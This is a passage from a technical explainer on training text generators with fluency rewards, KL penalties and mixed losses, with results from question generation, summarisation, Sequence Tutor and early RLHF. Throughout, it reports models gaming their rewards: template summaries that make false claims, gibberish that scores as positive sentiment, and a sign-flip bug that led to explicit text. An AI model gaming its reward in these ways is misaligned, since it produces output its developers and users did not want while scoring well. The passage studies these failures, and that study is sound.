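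The model trained for fluency generated, for example, "what is an example of a theory that can be solved in theory?" This question had a perplexity of 38, less than half the average for human questions, and an answer score of zero. The model trained on the answer reward often put the question word at the end, as in "southern california is famous for what?" This brings the question closer to the wording of the passage, which makes it easier for the answering model to match. Its questions had a higher average answer score than human-written ones, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that it might be exploiting the answering model.

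Combining the rewards removed most of the rise in perplexity while keeping over half of the gain in answer score. Yuan and colleagues had not yet collected human ratings, so it remained unclear whether the questions were better.

Hosking and Riedel (2019) supplied them in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*. They built the same kind of network, again rewarded negative perplexity and the score of a question-answering model, and kept the supervised loss. The table shows how each reward changed the automatic scores. A fall in perplexity is an improvement.

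| Reward | BLEU | Answer score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −1.9 | −3.7 | −13.4 |
| Answer | −4.5 | +3.9 | +226 |
| Both | −2.6 | +2.0 | −16.3 |

Combining the two rewards improved both rewarded scores and lowered perplexity more than the fluency reward did alone, but people rated the resulting questions significantly worse than those from the model without reward training. Hosking and Riedel had three people rate each of 300 questions from 1 to 5. The model trained on both rewards scored 3.05 for fluency and 2.75 for relevance, compared with 3.34 and 3.12 for the model without reward training. Human-written questions scored 4.67 and 4.72.

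The answer reward may have caused part of this drop, since it raised perplexity by 226 points when used alone. But the fluency reward was meant to prevent such damage, and it appeared to succeed when measured by perplexity but not when judged by the raters.

The fluency reward had its own typical failure, which was repetition. For a passage about the origins of the Methodist church, the model trained with fluency as its only reward wrote "according to the writings of the church's founders" and then repeated the phrase in a loop. This is the padding problem, and it occurred even though training still included the supervised loss. The raters did not score this model, so it isn't clear how common such loops were.

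Across all the rated questions, the language model's score had a correlation of 0.355 with human fluency ratings, so it accounts for about 13% of the variation in those ratings. The score identified the worst questions fairly well but didn't separate mediocre ones from good ones. Hosking and Riedel suggest using it to filter or rerank questions after generation, where the generator cannot learn to exploit it.

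Xie and colleagues tested the rewards one at a time on HotpotQA, whose questions require a reader to combine several facts. They also added rewards for relevance and answerability. The relevance reward came from a classifier trained to tell real questions from ones that belonged to another document or had a name swapped for a different one. The answerability reward was the confidence of a question-answering model. Three raters scored the fluency of each question on 200 test documents from 1 to 5 and, unless the question was unreadable, marked whether it was answerable.

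| Training | Change in fluency reward | Human fluency | Unreadable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | – | 3.98 | 11.8% | 67% |
| Fluency reward | +1.48 | 4.07 | 10.7% | 61% |
| Relevance reward | +1.06 | 4.24 | 4.4% | 70% |
| Answerability reward | +1.30 | 3.82 | 11.0% | 46% |
| All three | +1.57 | 4.10 | 10.0% | 53% |

The fluency reward raised human fluency ratings by only 0.09. The relevance reward raised them by 0.26 and cut the share of unreadable questions by more than half, although it improved perplexity less. The answerability reward seemed to improve perplexity almost as much as the fluency reward did, though the gain was not statistically significant, and human ratings fell. None of these results suggests that lower perplexity reliably means better writing.

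Xie and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well each reward agrees with human judgement. The relevance reward agreed most with the ratings, partly because its classifier had learned to detect names that don't appear in the document, a major source of errors. Their fluency reward hardly rose as human fluency ratings rose. They recommend checking how well a reward correlates with human judgement before training on it. This check would have given some warning in both studies, but a correlation measured before training can weaken once training changes the model's outputs.

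### Extra rules for a summariser

In the question experiments, the supervised loss was a second anchor. Laban and colleagues had no such term, because they trained their summariser without any reference summaries. It started from GPT-2, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, and learned from two scores:

1. A procedure picks 15 keywords in the article and blanks out every occurrence of them.
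2. A BERT model fills in the blanks, once with the help of the summary and once without it. The increase in the share of correct words is the coverage score.
3. A second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on news, gives the fluency score.
4. The reward is 5 × coverage + 1 × fluency, and self-critical training raises it.

Coverage alone doesn't reward grammatical English, because the blanks are content words and a list of keywords would fill many of them. The fluency score was needed to prevent this, but coverage had five times the weight and easily outweighed it. If each of the 15 keywords occurs once, filling one more blank correctly adds 1/15 to coverage and 0.33 to the reward, enough to offset a loss of a third of the fluency scale.

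Laban and colleagues found that the summariser produced undesirable patterns during training, so they added three rules, each of which subtracts 2 from the reward when a summary breaks it. Finished summaries averaged 0.404 for coverage, or 2.02 after weighting, so breaking one rule cancels almost all of the average reward for content.

- A summary must not repeat any run of three words.
- It must end with the token that marks the end of a text. Otherwise the model tended to run into the length limit in the middle of a sentence.
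- It must not follow a fixed template. The rule applies if any word appears at the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries.

The third rule deals with an exploit that is obvious only across many summaries, so no score for a single summary could detect it. At one point the model wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z" and filled the gaps with names from the article. Each sentence was fluent and mentioned relevant people, so it earned some coverage, but it often made false claims.

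The rules curbed the behaviour they targeted. In the final models, 2% of summaries broke the repetition rule, 5% the ending rule and 2.5% the template rule. On CNN/Daily Mail the summariser reached a ROUGE-1 score of 37.7, compared with 39.5 for the pointer-generator with coverage, a well-known supervised system. This is a good result for a model trained without reference summaries.

It also scored higher than human writers on both rewards, with 0.627 against 0.612 for fluency and 0.404 against 0.392 for coverage. One of the researchers checked 200 summaries from each of three systems for errors, without knowing which system had written them.

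| System | Fluency score | With an ungrammatical sentence | With an inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 0.508 | 7% | 11% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% | 31% |
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% | 24% |

The fluency score ranks the three systems in the opposite order to the quality of their grammar. This does not prove that the reward made the writing worse, because the Summary Loop copied shorter passages from the article, averaging 8 words against the pointer-generator's 25, and so had far more chances to make a mistake. But a useful fluency score should have been lower for text with those mistakes. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a language model favors likely sequences of words, which are not necessarily grammatical, and suggest adding a separate grammar check.

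The sentence-compression model had fewer ways to exploit its reward, since it could only delete words. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues averaged its fluency reward with two others, one for similarity in meaning to the original sentence and one for reaching a target length. Without the length reward, the model could produce whatever length scored best on the other two. Grammatical errors still appeared, mostly in the models that produced very short outputs.

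They also compared their trained model with a search procedure that tries many deletions for each sentence and keeps those that raise the fluency and similarity rewards. The search reached higher rewards than the trained model, but on one test set its F1 was only 0.637, against 0.711 for the trained model. The two methods were nearly equal on two other test sets, and the search did better on a fourth. The search also had to hit an exact length, which may have hurt its results. Even so, higher rewards did not reliably produce better compressions.

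### Grammar without meaning

Ignoring the input is particularly harmful when two models use language to cooperate. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe this problem, called language drift, in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. Researchers pretrain an agent on human text and then reward it only for completing a task with a partner, so it gradually loses both the grammar and the meanings of the language it started with. Lewis and colleagues' negotiation models risked the same drift when both partners learned together.

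*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) compares two remedies for language drift. The first adds a language model's log-likelihood of the message to the reward. The second also adds a grounding loss, which ties the message to an image. The language-model term alone reduced drift somewhat but didn't preserve the words' meanings. Agents trained with both kept the original grammar and meanings best and communicated most successfully.

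Training with the task reward alone made word frequencies flatter than in natural language and the messages repetitive. Adding the language-model term made word frequencies much more uneven than in natural language, because the agents overused common grammatical words. A message full of such words can have a high likelihood under a language model but give the partner very little information. The grounded agents stayed closest to the original frequencies.

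The comparison supports combining likelihood with a check on meaning in the reward. In question generation, the relevance classifier served as a similar check, and it improved fluency more than the fluency reward did.

Lu and colleagues train agents without a scoring model, so the agents have no fluency score to exploit. They copy the agent to create a teacher, train the teacher on the task, and then train the original agent to imitate samples of the teacher's messages. Repeating this cycle reduced drift and improved task performance in a simple signalling game and a translation game.

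### Likelihood paired with a preference model

Likelihood is still used as a reward, sometimes combined with other scores. Xue and colleagues include it to encourage grammatical and relevant text, but they multiply it by the preference model's score because, they say, the most likely text is often repetitive and generic. The preference model can learn to give bland but likely sentences lower scores if the generator produces them often and human writers rarely do.

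The generator continues a given passage by adding either a single word or a longer phrase from retrieved documents at each step. It is trained as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. If one continuation has twice the reward of another, the model should write it twice as often. Ordinary policy gradient training instead aims to maximize the average reward, which it could do by always writing the single best-scoring text.

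Xue and colleagues removed each half of the reward in turn to see what it contributes. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts as a group resemble human texts, and the diversity score measures how little repetition they contain. Higher is better for both. The researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles and used the legal texts to test how well the models adapt to another subject.

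| Reward | MAUVE, Wikipedia | Diversity, Wikipedia | MAUVE, legal texts | Diversity, legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 28.25 | 89.91 | 30.49 | 92.53 |
| Preference model only | 29.09 | 92.77 | 29.79 | 94.72 |
| Both | 31.65 | 92.48 | 32.17 | 93.00 |

Likelihood alone gave the least diverse text in both cases, as expected from the generic-text problem. But removing it also lowered MAUVE, so it contributed something that the preference model did not. Combining the two raised MAUVE by about 1.7 to 3.4 points. These scores are automatic, and Xue and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their complete system against other generators, so the individual rewards have no human ratings.

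An earlier attempt at a similar pairing was less successful. Hosking and Riedel also trained a classifier to tell human questions from generated ones and rewarded the generator for fooling it. When they added this reward to the other two and updated the classifier during training, people rated the questions 2.89 for fluency, compared with 3.05 without the classifier and 3.34 without reward training. They concluded that the classifier had not learned a useful distinction. A preference model therefore helps only if it has learned what separates good writing from bad, and even then it can miss some faults.

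The training method may matter as much as the second score. A GFlowNet spreads its output over many good texts, but a generator trained on a plain fluency reward can settle on a few very likely ones because the reward has no entropy term to prevent it.

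## How do these methods relate to the KL penalty?

A KL penalty has two terms. One is a fluency reward, and the other is an entropy term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over many texts. The mixed loss also contains a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction. These differences are easier to understand by comparing each method's optimum, which is the model that perfect training would produce.

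Below, p(y) is the probability of a text y under the reference model, q(y) is its probability under the model being trained, and r(y) is its reward. All three also depend on the input. A model that summarises a new article doesn't have access to the summary a person wrote for it, so r(y) is the average score of y over all the references that people might have written.

### A fluency reward has a single best text

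Suppose the fluency reward is the total log-probability of the text, with weight b. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\big[r(y) + b\log p(y)\big]$$

This is the average of the bracketed expression over the texts that the model writes. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the optimal model gives all its probability to the one text with the highest value (ties aside). Dividing the log-probability by the number of words, as several fluency rewards do, can change which text that is, but the optimal model still writes only one text.

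Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the same outcome for training on a reward alone and call it distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because the objective penalises putting any probability on a text other than the best one. They concede that someone reading a translation or a summary may need only one good output. For those tasks, it matters which text the model settles on. A good sentence can be worded in many ways, so each wording has a tiny probability, and a stock phrase can be more probable than any of them.

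### Entropy turns the fluency reward into a KL penalty

The entropy of the model is the average of −log q(y) over its own texts. It is zero for a model that always writes the same thing and grows as the model varies its output. Adding b times the entropy to the objective gives

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) + b\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) - b\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

KL(q‖p) measures how far the trained model q diverges from the reference model p, averaged over texts that q writes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma that the negative of this divergence equals the entropy of q plus the average log-probability of q's texts under p.

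The optimum is no longer a single text. It is

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) give a short proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Rewriting the objective in terms of q* gives b log Z − b KL(q‖q*). Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q*.

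In practice, the penalty is included in the reward, so a sampled text y receives r(y) − b log(q(y)/p(y)), and policy gradient training proceeds as usual. This reward depends on the model being trained, which adds a second term to the gradient, but that term averages to zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged.

Comparing log p with log q also avoids two faults of plain likelihood, which penalizes rare words and long texts. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.0001 in its context. With b at 0.02, a fluency reward deducts 0.18 for using it. A KL penalty deducts nothing if the generator and the reference model give the name the same probability, because the two log-probabilities cancel. For the same reason, length alone does not increase the penalty. The reference model is also normally a copy of the generator, so its probabilities depend on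 the input, unlike those of most fluency models.

Entropy would not be enough by itself. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) analyses an objective with an entropy term but no language model. Its optimum gives each text a weight of exp(r/b), however odd the text. With a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings. At b = 0.02, a string with a reward of 0.5 has a weight of about 7 × 10¹⁰ and one with a reward of zero has a weight of 1, but there are so many random strings that their total weight would be greater. Norouzi and colleagues instead used the formula to sample altered versions of the human reference, with small edits more likely than large ones, and trained on these with cross-entropy.

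### Cross-entropy penalises the opposite direction

A mixed loss with a weight of w on cross-entropy maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) + w\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

Here p is the distribution of human-written texts, which the reference model approximates. The second sum equals −KL(p‖q) plus a constant, so the mixed loss also penalises a KL divergence, but one averaged over human texts instead of the model's own. Researchers usually call KL(q‖p) the reverse KL and KL(p‖q) the forward KL. Norouzi and colleagues observed in 2016 that supervised training and entropy-regularised reward training minimise KL divergences in opposite directions.

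The direction of the KL penalty matters because each direction penalizes a different fault. KL(q‖p) is large when the model often writes texts that are improbable under p, such as strings of fragments. KL(p‖q) is large when the model gives human texts too little probability, regardless of where it puts the rest. Suppose a model gives every human text a fifth of its probability under p and puts the other four fifths on gibberish. KL(p‖q) is then only log 5, or about 1.6, but KL(q‖p) is infinite if p gives the gibberish no probability.

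To find the optimum of the mixed loss, consider what happens when the model moves a little probability onto a text y. The objective rises at the rate r(y) + w p(y)/q(y). At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every text that the model writes, because otherwise moving probability from one to another would still help. Calling the common rate m and solving for q gives

$$q(y) = \frac{w\,p(y)}{m - r(y)}$$

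where m takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) published this formula in an analysis of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives it for language models alongside the optimum of the KL penalty.

Both derivations assume that p gives every text some probability, but a collection of human writing doesn't. For a text that isn't in the collection, the cross-entropy part of the rate is zero, which leaves only r(y). If r(y) is higher than m, moving probability from the human texts to that text raises the objective. As the human texts lose probability, their ratios p/q rise, and so does m. This continues until m equals r(y), and the absent text keeps the remaining probability.

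### The three optima in one example

In this invented example, b and w are both 0.02, close to the 0.017 that Google's translation team gave cross-entropy. The possible outputs are:

- a million good sentences, which share a probability of 0.9 and each earn a reward of 0.40
- one generic sentence, with a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.35
- one string of fragments, with a reward of 0.50, a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference model, and no occurrence in the human data

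| Training objective | Good sentences, together | Generic sentence | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Fluency reward | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| KL penalty | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.00000002% |
| Mixed loss | 18.0% | 1.3% | 80.7% |

With the fluency reward, the generic sentence scores 0.35 + 0.02 log 0.1 = 0.304. Each good sentence has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and scores 0.122, while the fragments score −0.053. No value of b makes a good sentence score highest. The fragments score highest when b is below about 0.006, and the generic sentence scores highest when b is above that.

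The KL penalty gives the good sentences a combined weight of 0.9 × e²⁰, the generic sentence 0.1 × e^17.5, and the fragments 10⁻¹² × e²⁵. Entropy makes the difference, because a model that spreads its output evenly over a million sentences gets an entropy bonus of 0.02 × log 1,000,000 = 0.276, which offsets almost all of the 0.278 penalty on each sentence for being improbable.

With the mixed loss, m has to rise to 0.50, the reward of the fragments. The good sentences then have probability 0.02 × 0.9/0.10 = 0.18, the generic sentence has 0.02 × 0.1/0.15 = 0.013, and the fragments have the remaining 0.807. The fragments disappear only if w is above about 0.10, when the human texts account for all the probability. The KL penalty leaves a much wider margin, since b would have to fall to about 0.0036 before the fragments had half the probability.

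The result hardly depends on the fragments being absent from the human data. If they had a probability of 10⁻¹² there too, m would settle slightly above 0.50 and they would still make up 80.7% of the model's output. The direction of the penalty matters much more. For this fragment-writing model, the mixed loss adds a KL(p‖q) penalty of only 0.02 × 1.65 = 0.033, while the average reward is 0.085 higher than for human text. A KL penalty with the same weight, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction, would be 0.02 × 21.8 = 0.436.

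*EMA Policy Gradient* translates one penalty into the other, which gives another way to see this. A penalty on KL(p‖q) with reward r has the same optimum as a penalty on KL(q‖p) with reward −w log(m − r), up to a constant. The new reward enlarges differences near the top of the scale. If the fragments have a probability of 10⁻¹² in both distributions, their lead of 0.10 over the good sentences becomes a lead of 0.58, which is enough to overcome their tiny starting probability.

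Experiments with recent reasoning models disagree about which direction of the KL penalty works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results in mathematics from penalising KL(q‖p), probably because the other direction kept the model's entropy too high. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports the opposite, but its reference was a makeshift distribution built from the current model. The researchers didn't want the model to imitate this reference closely, so they preferred KL(p‖q), which only stops the model from dropping plausible words. Penalising KL(q‖p) makes more sense when the model should imitate the reference closely, as it should when the reference is a model of readable text and the reward is ROUGE. These comparisons measure performance on reasoning tasks, so they don't show which direction keeps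 text more readable.

### Why mixed training did better than its optimum

Paulus and colleagues gave cross-entropy a weight of 0.0016. With that weight, the optimum in the example would leave 98.5% of the probability on fragments. Yet their mixed-loss summaries were the most readable of the three kinds they tested, so the optimum evidently predicts poorly what their training produced.

One reason is that training starts from good text. A policy gradient can only reinforce texts that the model samples, and a string with a probability of 10⁻¹² appears about once in a trillion samples. The model can still reach such a string in small steps, such as dropping one verb and then another, but each step takes many updates. Meanwhile, the cross-entropy term keeps raising the probability of the missing verbs.

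Training also stops long before a model gets near an optimum of this kind. Google's team ended the reward stage when BLEU on held-out sentences stopped improving. The example also assumes that a model can set the probability of each text independently. A real network uses the same parameters for all its texts, so it can't easily produce fragments for some inputs without changing its output for others.

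This explanation implies that the protection can fail if a different network, a longer run or a higher learning rate brings the model closer to the optimum of the same loss. The ROUGE model that Scialom and colleagues trained also had a cross-entropy term in its loss, and its summaries still ended in meaningless text.

Early stopping also makes the methods more alike in practice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty in training from human feedback often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set KL distance. But a KL penalty would suppress the fragments no matter how long training lasted, whereas a mixed loss with a small weight depends on someone ending the run in time.

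### Sequence Tutor

Jaques and colleagues compared a fluency reward with a KL penalty in *Sequence Tutor*. An early version, RL Tuner, appeared in *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning*, a 2016 post from Magenta, Google's project on machine-made music.

Jaques and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. A frozen copy became the reference model. Another copy then learned from rewards based on a textbook of melody writing, for example for staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs. They stressed that these rules were an incomplete measure of a good melody, so the model had to keep what it had learned from real songs. The rules had very different weights. The penalty for a note in an excessively long run of repeats was 100 points, while the reward for a melody with a unique highest or lowest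 note was 3.

For the fluency reward, each note a that follows the notes s earns

$$\log p(a \mid s) + \frac{r_T(a, s)}{c}$$

where r_T is the reward from the music rules. Multiplying by c gives r_T + c log p, so c plays the part of b. The KL version instead maximises

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

for whole melodies.

They used Q-learning and two of its relatives instead of a policy gradient. With the fluency reward they used Q-learning itself, which trains a network to estimate, for every possible next note, the total reward still to come if the melody continues as well as possible. For the KL penalty they used the two relatives, Ψ-learning and G-learning. In Ψ-learning, the network's estimate includes log p. In G-learning, the network estimates only the part that comes from the reward, and the program multiplies exp(G) by the reference model's probability when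 it picks a note. Both methods should have the same optimum.

The table gives percentages from 100,000 melodies per model, with c at 0.5.

| Measure | Supervised model | Fluency reward (Q) | KL penalty (Ψ) | KL penalty (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats (lower is better) | 63.3 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Notes out of key (lower is better) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 28.7 |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
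| Resolved leaps | 77.2 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 52.2 |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 37.1 |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

All three reward-trained models almost eliminated the long runs of repeated notes, which were the supervised model's worst problem. The Q and Ψ models also improved on most of the other rules and performed about equally well. Ψ and G differ more from each other, and since they share an objective, the difference must come from how the two algorithms learn.

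A fourth model, trained on the music rules alone, provides direct evidence that a supervised start does not keep a model close to the reference without an anchor. It started from the same supervised weights, but its notes ended up with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen reference copy, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. With 38 possible actions at each step, that made the melodies no more likely under the reference model than random notes. On real melodies, the supervised model had a log-perplexity of 0.25, or a typical probability of 0.78. The anchored models stayed closer to the reference than the reward-only model did, even after three million training steps.

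The evidence comparing the fluency reward with the KL penalty is weaker. In theory, the fluency reward leads to a single best melody, so after training Jaques and colleagues sampled notes in proportion to exp(Q) instead of always choosing the note with the highest value. Since Q contains log p + r_T/c, each note's weight is p × exp(r_T/c) times a factor for the rest of the melody. The optimum of the KL penalty has almost the same form, but the factor differs because Q-learning counts only the best continuation, while Ψ-learning adds up all of them. Sampling therefore restored much of the variety that the missing entropy term would have provided, so the near-tie doesn't show that the term is unnecessary.

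Training also used a discount that made each note's reward count half as much as the one before, so none of the models exactly optimised the theory's objective for whole melodies.

Listeners on Mechanical Turk then gave 192 ratings of which melody in a pair they preferred. All three reward-trained models did significantly better than the supervised one. The Q and Ψ models both beat G and did not differ significantly from each other. The reward-only model was not in the study, so the ratings show that the music rules made the melodies more pleasant, but not how much the anchor contributed.

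The G model's melodies had the highest probability under the reference, but listeners liked them less than the other two models' melodies. They included runs of repeated notes, though the first row of the table counts only excessive runs. Jaques and colleagues attribute the repetition to G-learning multiplying by the probabilities of the supervised reference model, which strongly favoured repeating notes. They could have kept all the models closer to the data by raising c, but they thought the melodies sounded best at 0.5.

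In a second experiment, the networks wrote molecules as strings of characters. The reward depended on whether a string described a valid molecule, how easy the molecule would be to make, and two measures of how suitable it might be as a drug. The model exploited this reward, for example by writing the one-atom molecule "N" repeatedly or producing long chains of carbon, so the researchers added penalties to stop this.

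With Ψ-learning, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the average score for ease of synthesis also improved. One drug measure, based on how a molecule divides between water and an oily solvent, rose from 2.07 to 4.21. An overall estimate of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. The new molecules were simpler and contained more carbon. Simple strings are more often valid and score well on the other measures that improved. Carbon was already very likely under the reference model, so the KL penalty did little to discourage these molecules.

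The method came from KL control, a branch of control theory that Todorov, Kappen and others had developed earlier, in which a controller maximises a reward while staying close to a prior way of acting. Ψ-learning originally used the controller from the previous round of training as its prior, and G-learning used a uniform one. Sequence Tutor replaced these with a network trained on data. The penalty then served to preserve what the network had learned from the data, whereas before it had mainly kept learning stable.

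### Matching a target

The objective for training on a reward with a KL penalty equals a constant minus b KL(q‖q*), so maximising it brings the model q as close as possible to the distribution q*. Korbak and colleagues therefore place the method between reward maximisation, which looks for the highest-scoring output, and distribution matching, which first specifies what share of the output each text should have and then trains a model to reproduce those shares.

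Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about which texts to write, exp(r/b) is the evidence from the reward, and q* is the revised belief. In the example, the prior odds of the fragments against the good sentences are 1.1 × 10⁻¹² to 1. The fragments' higher reward multiplies these odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them to only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.

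On this view, training can go wrong in two ways. The target may be bad because the reward is flawed or b is too small, or training may fail to reach a good target. Either problem could produce fragments in the output, but the two need different remedies.

The effect of reversing a KL divergence depends on which distributions it compares. Distributional policy gradients, a method Korbak and colleagues compare with the KL penalty, minimises KL(target‖q) instead of KL(q‖target). If the target and the network's capacity are the same, both have the same perfect solution, and the direction affects only how training gets there and what happens when the network can't match the target. Reversing the penalty between the model q and the reference p is a bigger change, because it alters the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues,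 2025) makes this point against the common rule of thumb that KL(q‖p) concentrates a model on a few outputs and KL(p‖q) spreads it over many. The rule would be wrong in the example, where the KL(p‖q) penalty puts 81% of the probability on one string.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that the method succeeds because of the KL term rather than the reward maximisation. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning degenerates without the term, while distribution matching works well and is not reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning does not always degenerate without a KL term. Li and colleagues trained a summariser on BERTScore alone, with neither a KL penalty nor a cross-entropy term, and it did not collapse. A reward that is hard to exploit, a supervised start and a limited number of updates can be enough to prevent collapse.

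The theory also offers only limited guidance on choosing settings such as b, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge. Like the mixing weight, b is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward.

### Only as good as the reference

A KL penalty compares the model with the reference, not directly with human writing, so it protects readability only to the extent that the reference gives unreadable text much lower probability than readable text. In the example, the fragments are harmless because the reference gives them a probability of 10⁻¹². If it gave them 0.6%, with the same rewards and the same b, they would make up half of the optimum's output. Their share depends on their combined probability, which could be spread across billions of different broken texts that the metric rewards.

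The penalty's weight, b, also matters. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that if the reference gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, so it can't collapse onto a few. This is correct but weak, because "some probability" can be as little as one in a billion. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calculates how large a reward lead one option needs to take nearly all the probability. By that formula, an option with a 1% probability under the reference reaches 99% once its reward lead is 9.2 times b. If b is 0.02, a lead of 0.18 is enough.

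*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward objective, which always favours the best-scoring output. The KL penalty only counteracts this tendency and needs careful tuning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise finds that, with weak regularisation, a KL penalty in either direction tends to define a target distribution concentrated on a few outputs.

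The penalty also applies equally to good and bad departures from the reference. If the string with a probability of 10⁻¹² were a brilliant sentence instead of a series of fragments, the optimum would suppress it just as firmly. This becomes a practical problem when the reference is overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied this in control tasks, where the reference was a model of an expert's actions. The researchers kept the reference's average action fixed and narrowed the spread of its predictions. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable or stopped improving.

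## What did the KL penalty replace, and what survived?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) replaced ROUGE and BLEU with a reward model of human preferences, and replaced the cross-entropy term used in earlier summarisation work with a KL penalty. They applied this combination to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models.

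### A penalty with a target

Labelers picked the best of four outputs for the same input. The team trained a reward model r to predict the labelers' choices and rescaled its output to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's texts. They then trained the generator with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. The reward included the penalty in the form already given, r(y) − b log(q(y)/p(y)).

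The formula applies the penalty to the whole text. Because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the penalty can be split among the tokens without changing the total. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply a penalty at every token and add the reward model's score at the last one. The model then gets a separate signal at each point where it departs from the reference model, which a single ROUGE score for the finished summary can't provide.

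Rescaling the reward removes one reason why mixing weights were so hard to copy from one system to another. The right b still depended on the task, and Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Even with the same b, runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference. For some experiments the team therefore fixed the distance and let b vary:

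$$e_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{target}}{\mathrm{KL}_{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

If the target is 10 and the model has drifted to 15, the relative error is 0.5. The clip cuts this to 0.2, so b rises by 2%. At that rate b doubles in 35 steps.

In one task, the model continued a passage from a novel with 24 tokens of happy text, with a KL target of 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). This is about 0.42 nats per token, so a typical token in the trained model's output was about 1.5 times as probable under that model as under the reference model.

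### Gibberish with a high score

Ziegler and colleagues also tried training without the penalty. For this test they replaced the labelers with a classifier that estimates the probability that an Amazon review is positive, and used its log-odds as the reward. The model produced the same string for three unrelated passages from novels, a run of repeated words such as "instantly" and "easily". Its outputs received average log-odds of about 8, or a 99.97% probability of being positive.

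They then rewarded entropy directly, aiming for 30 nats. The outputs became more varied but remained gibberish, and phrases such as "Love this ride instantly" appeared after every passage. This agrees with the theory that entropy helps keep text readable only in combination with the text's likelihood under a language model.

A rough calculation shows why the full penalty stops this. Suppose the reference gives each of the 24 tokens a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained model is nearly certain of them. The KL divergence is then 24 × 6.9, or 166 nats. With b at 0.1, the penalty would be 16.6 points, twice the reward for the gibberish.

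A bug during the project showed that the KL penalty could keep text fluent even when people would not want it. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model therefore kept writing natural language while optimizing for the outputs that labelers liked least. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model wrote nothing else.

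Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. First, it works as an entropy bonus. Second, it keeps the model's outputs similar to the texts on which the reward model was trained. Third, in the style tasks it was part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the team relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. Of these, only the third had been Paulus and colleagues' reason for mixing in cross-entropy. The second addresses a new problem, since a learned reward can become meaningless on unfamiliar text.

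### The starting point still mattered

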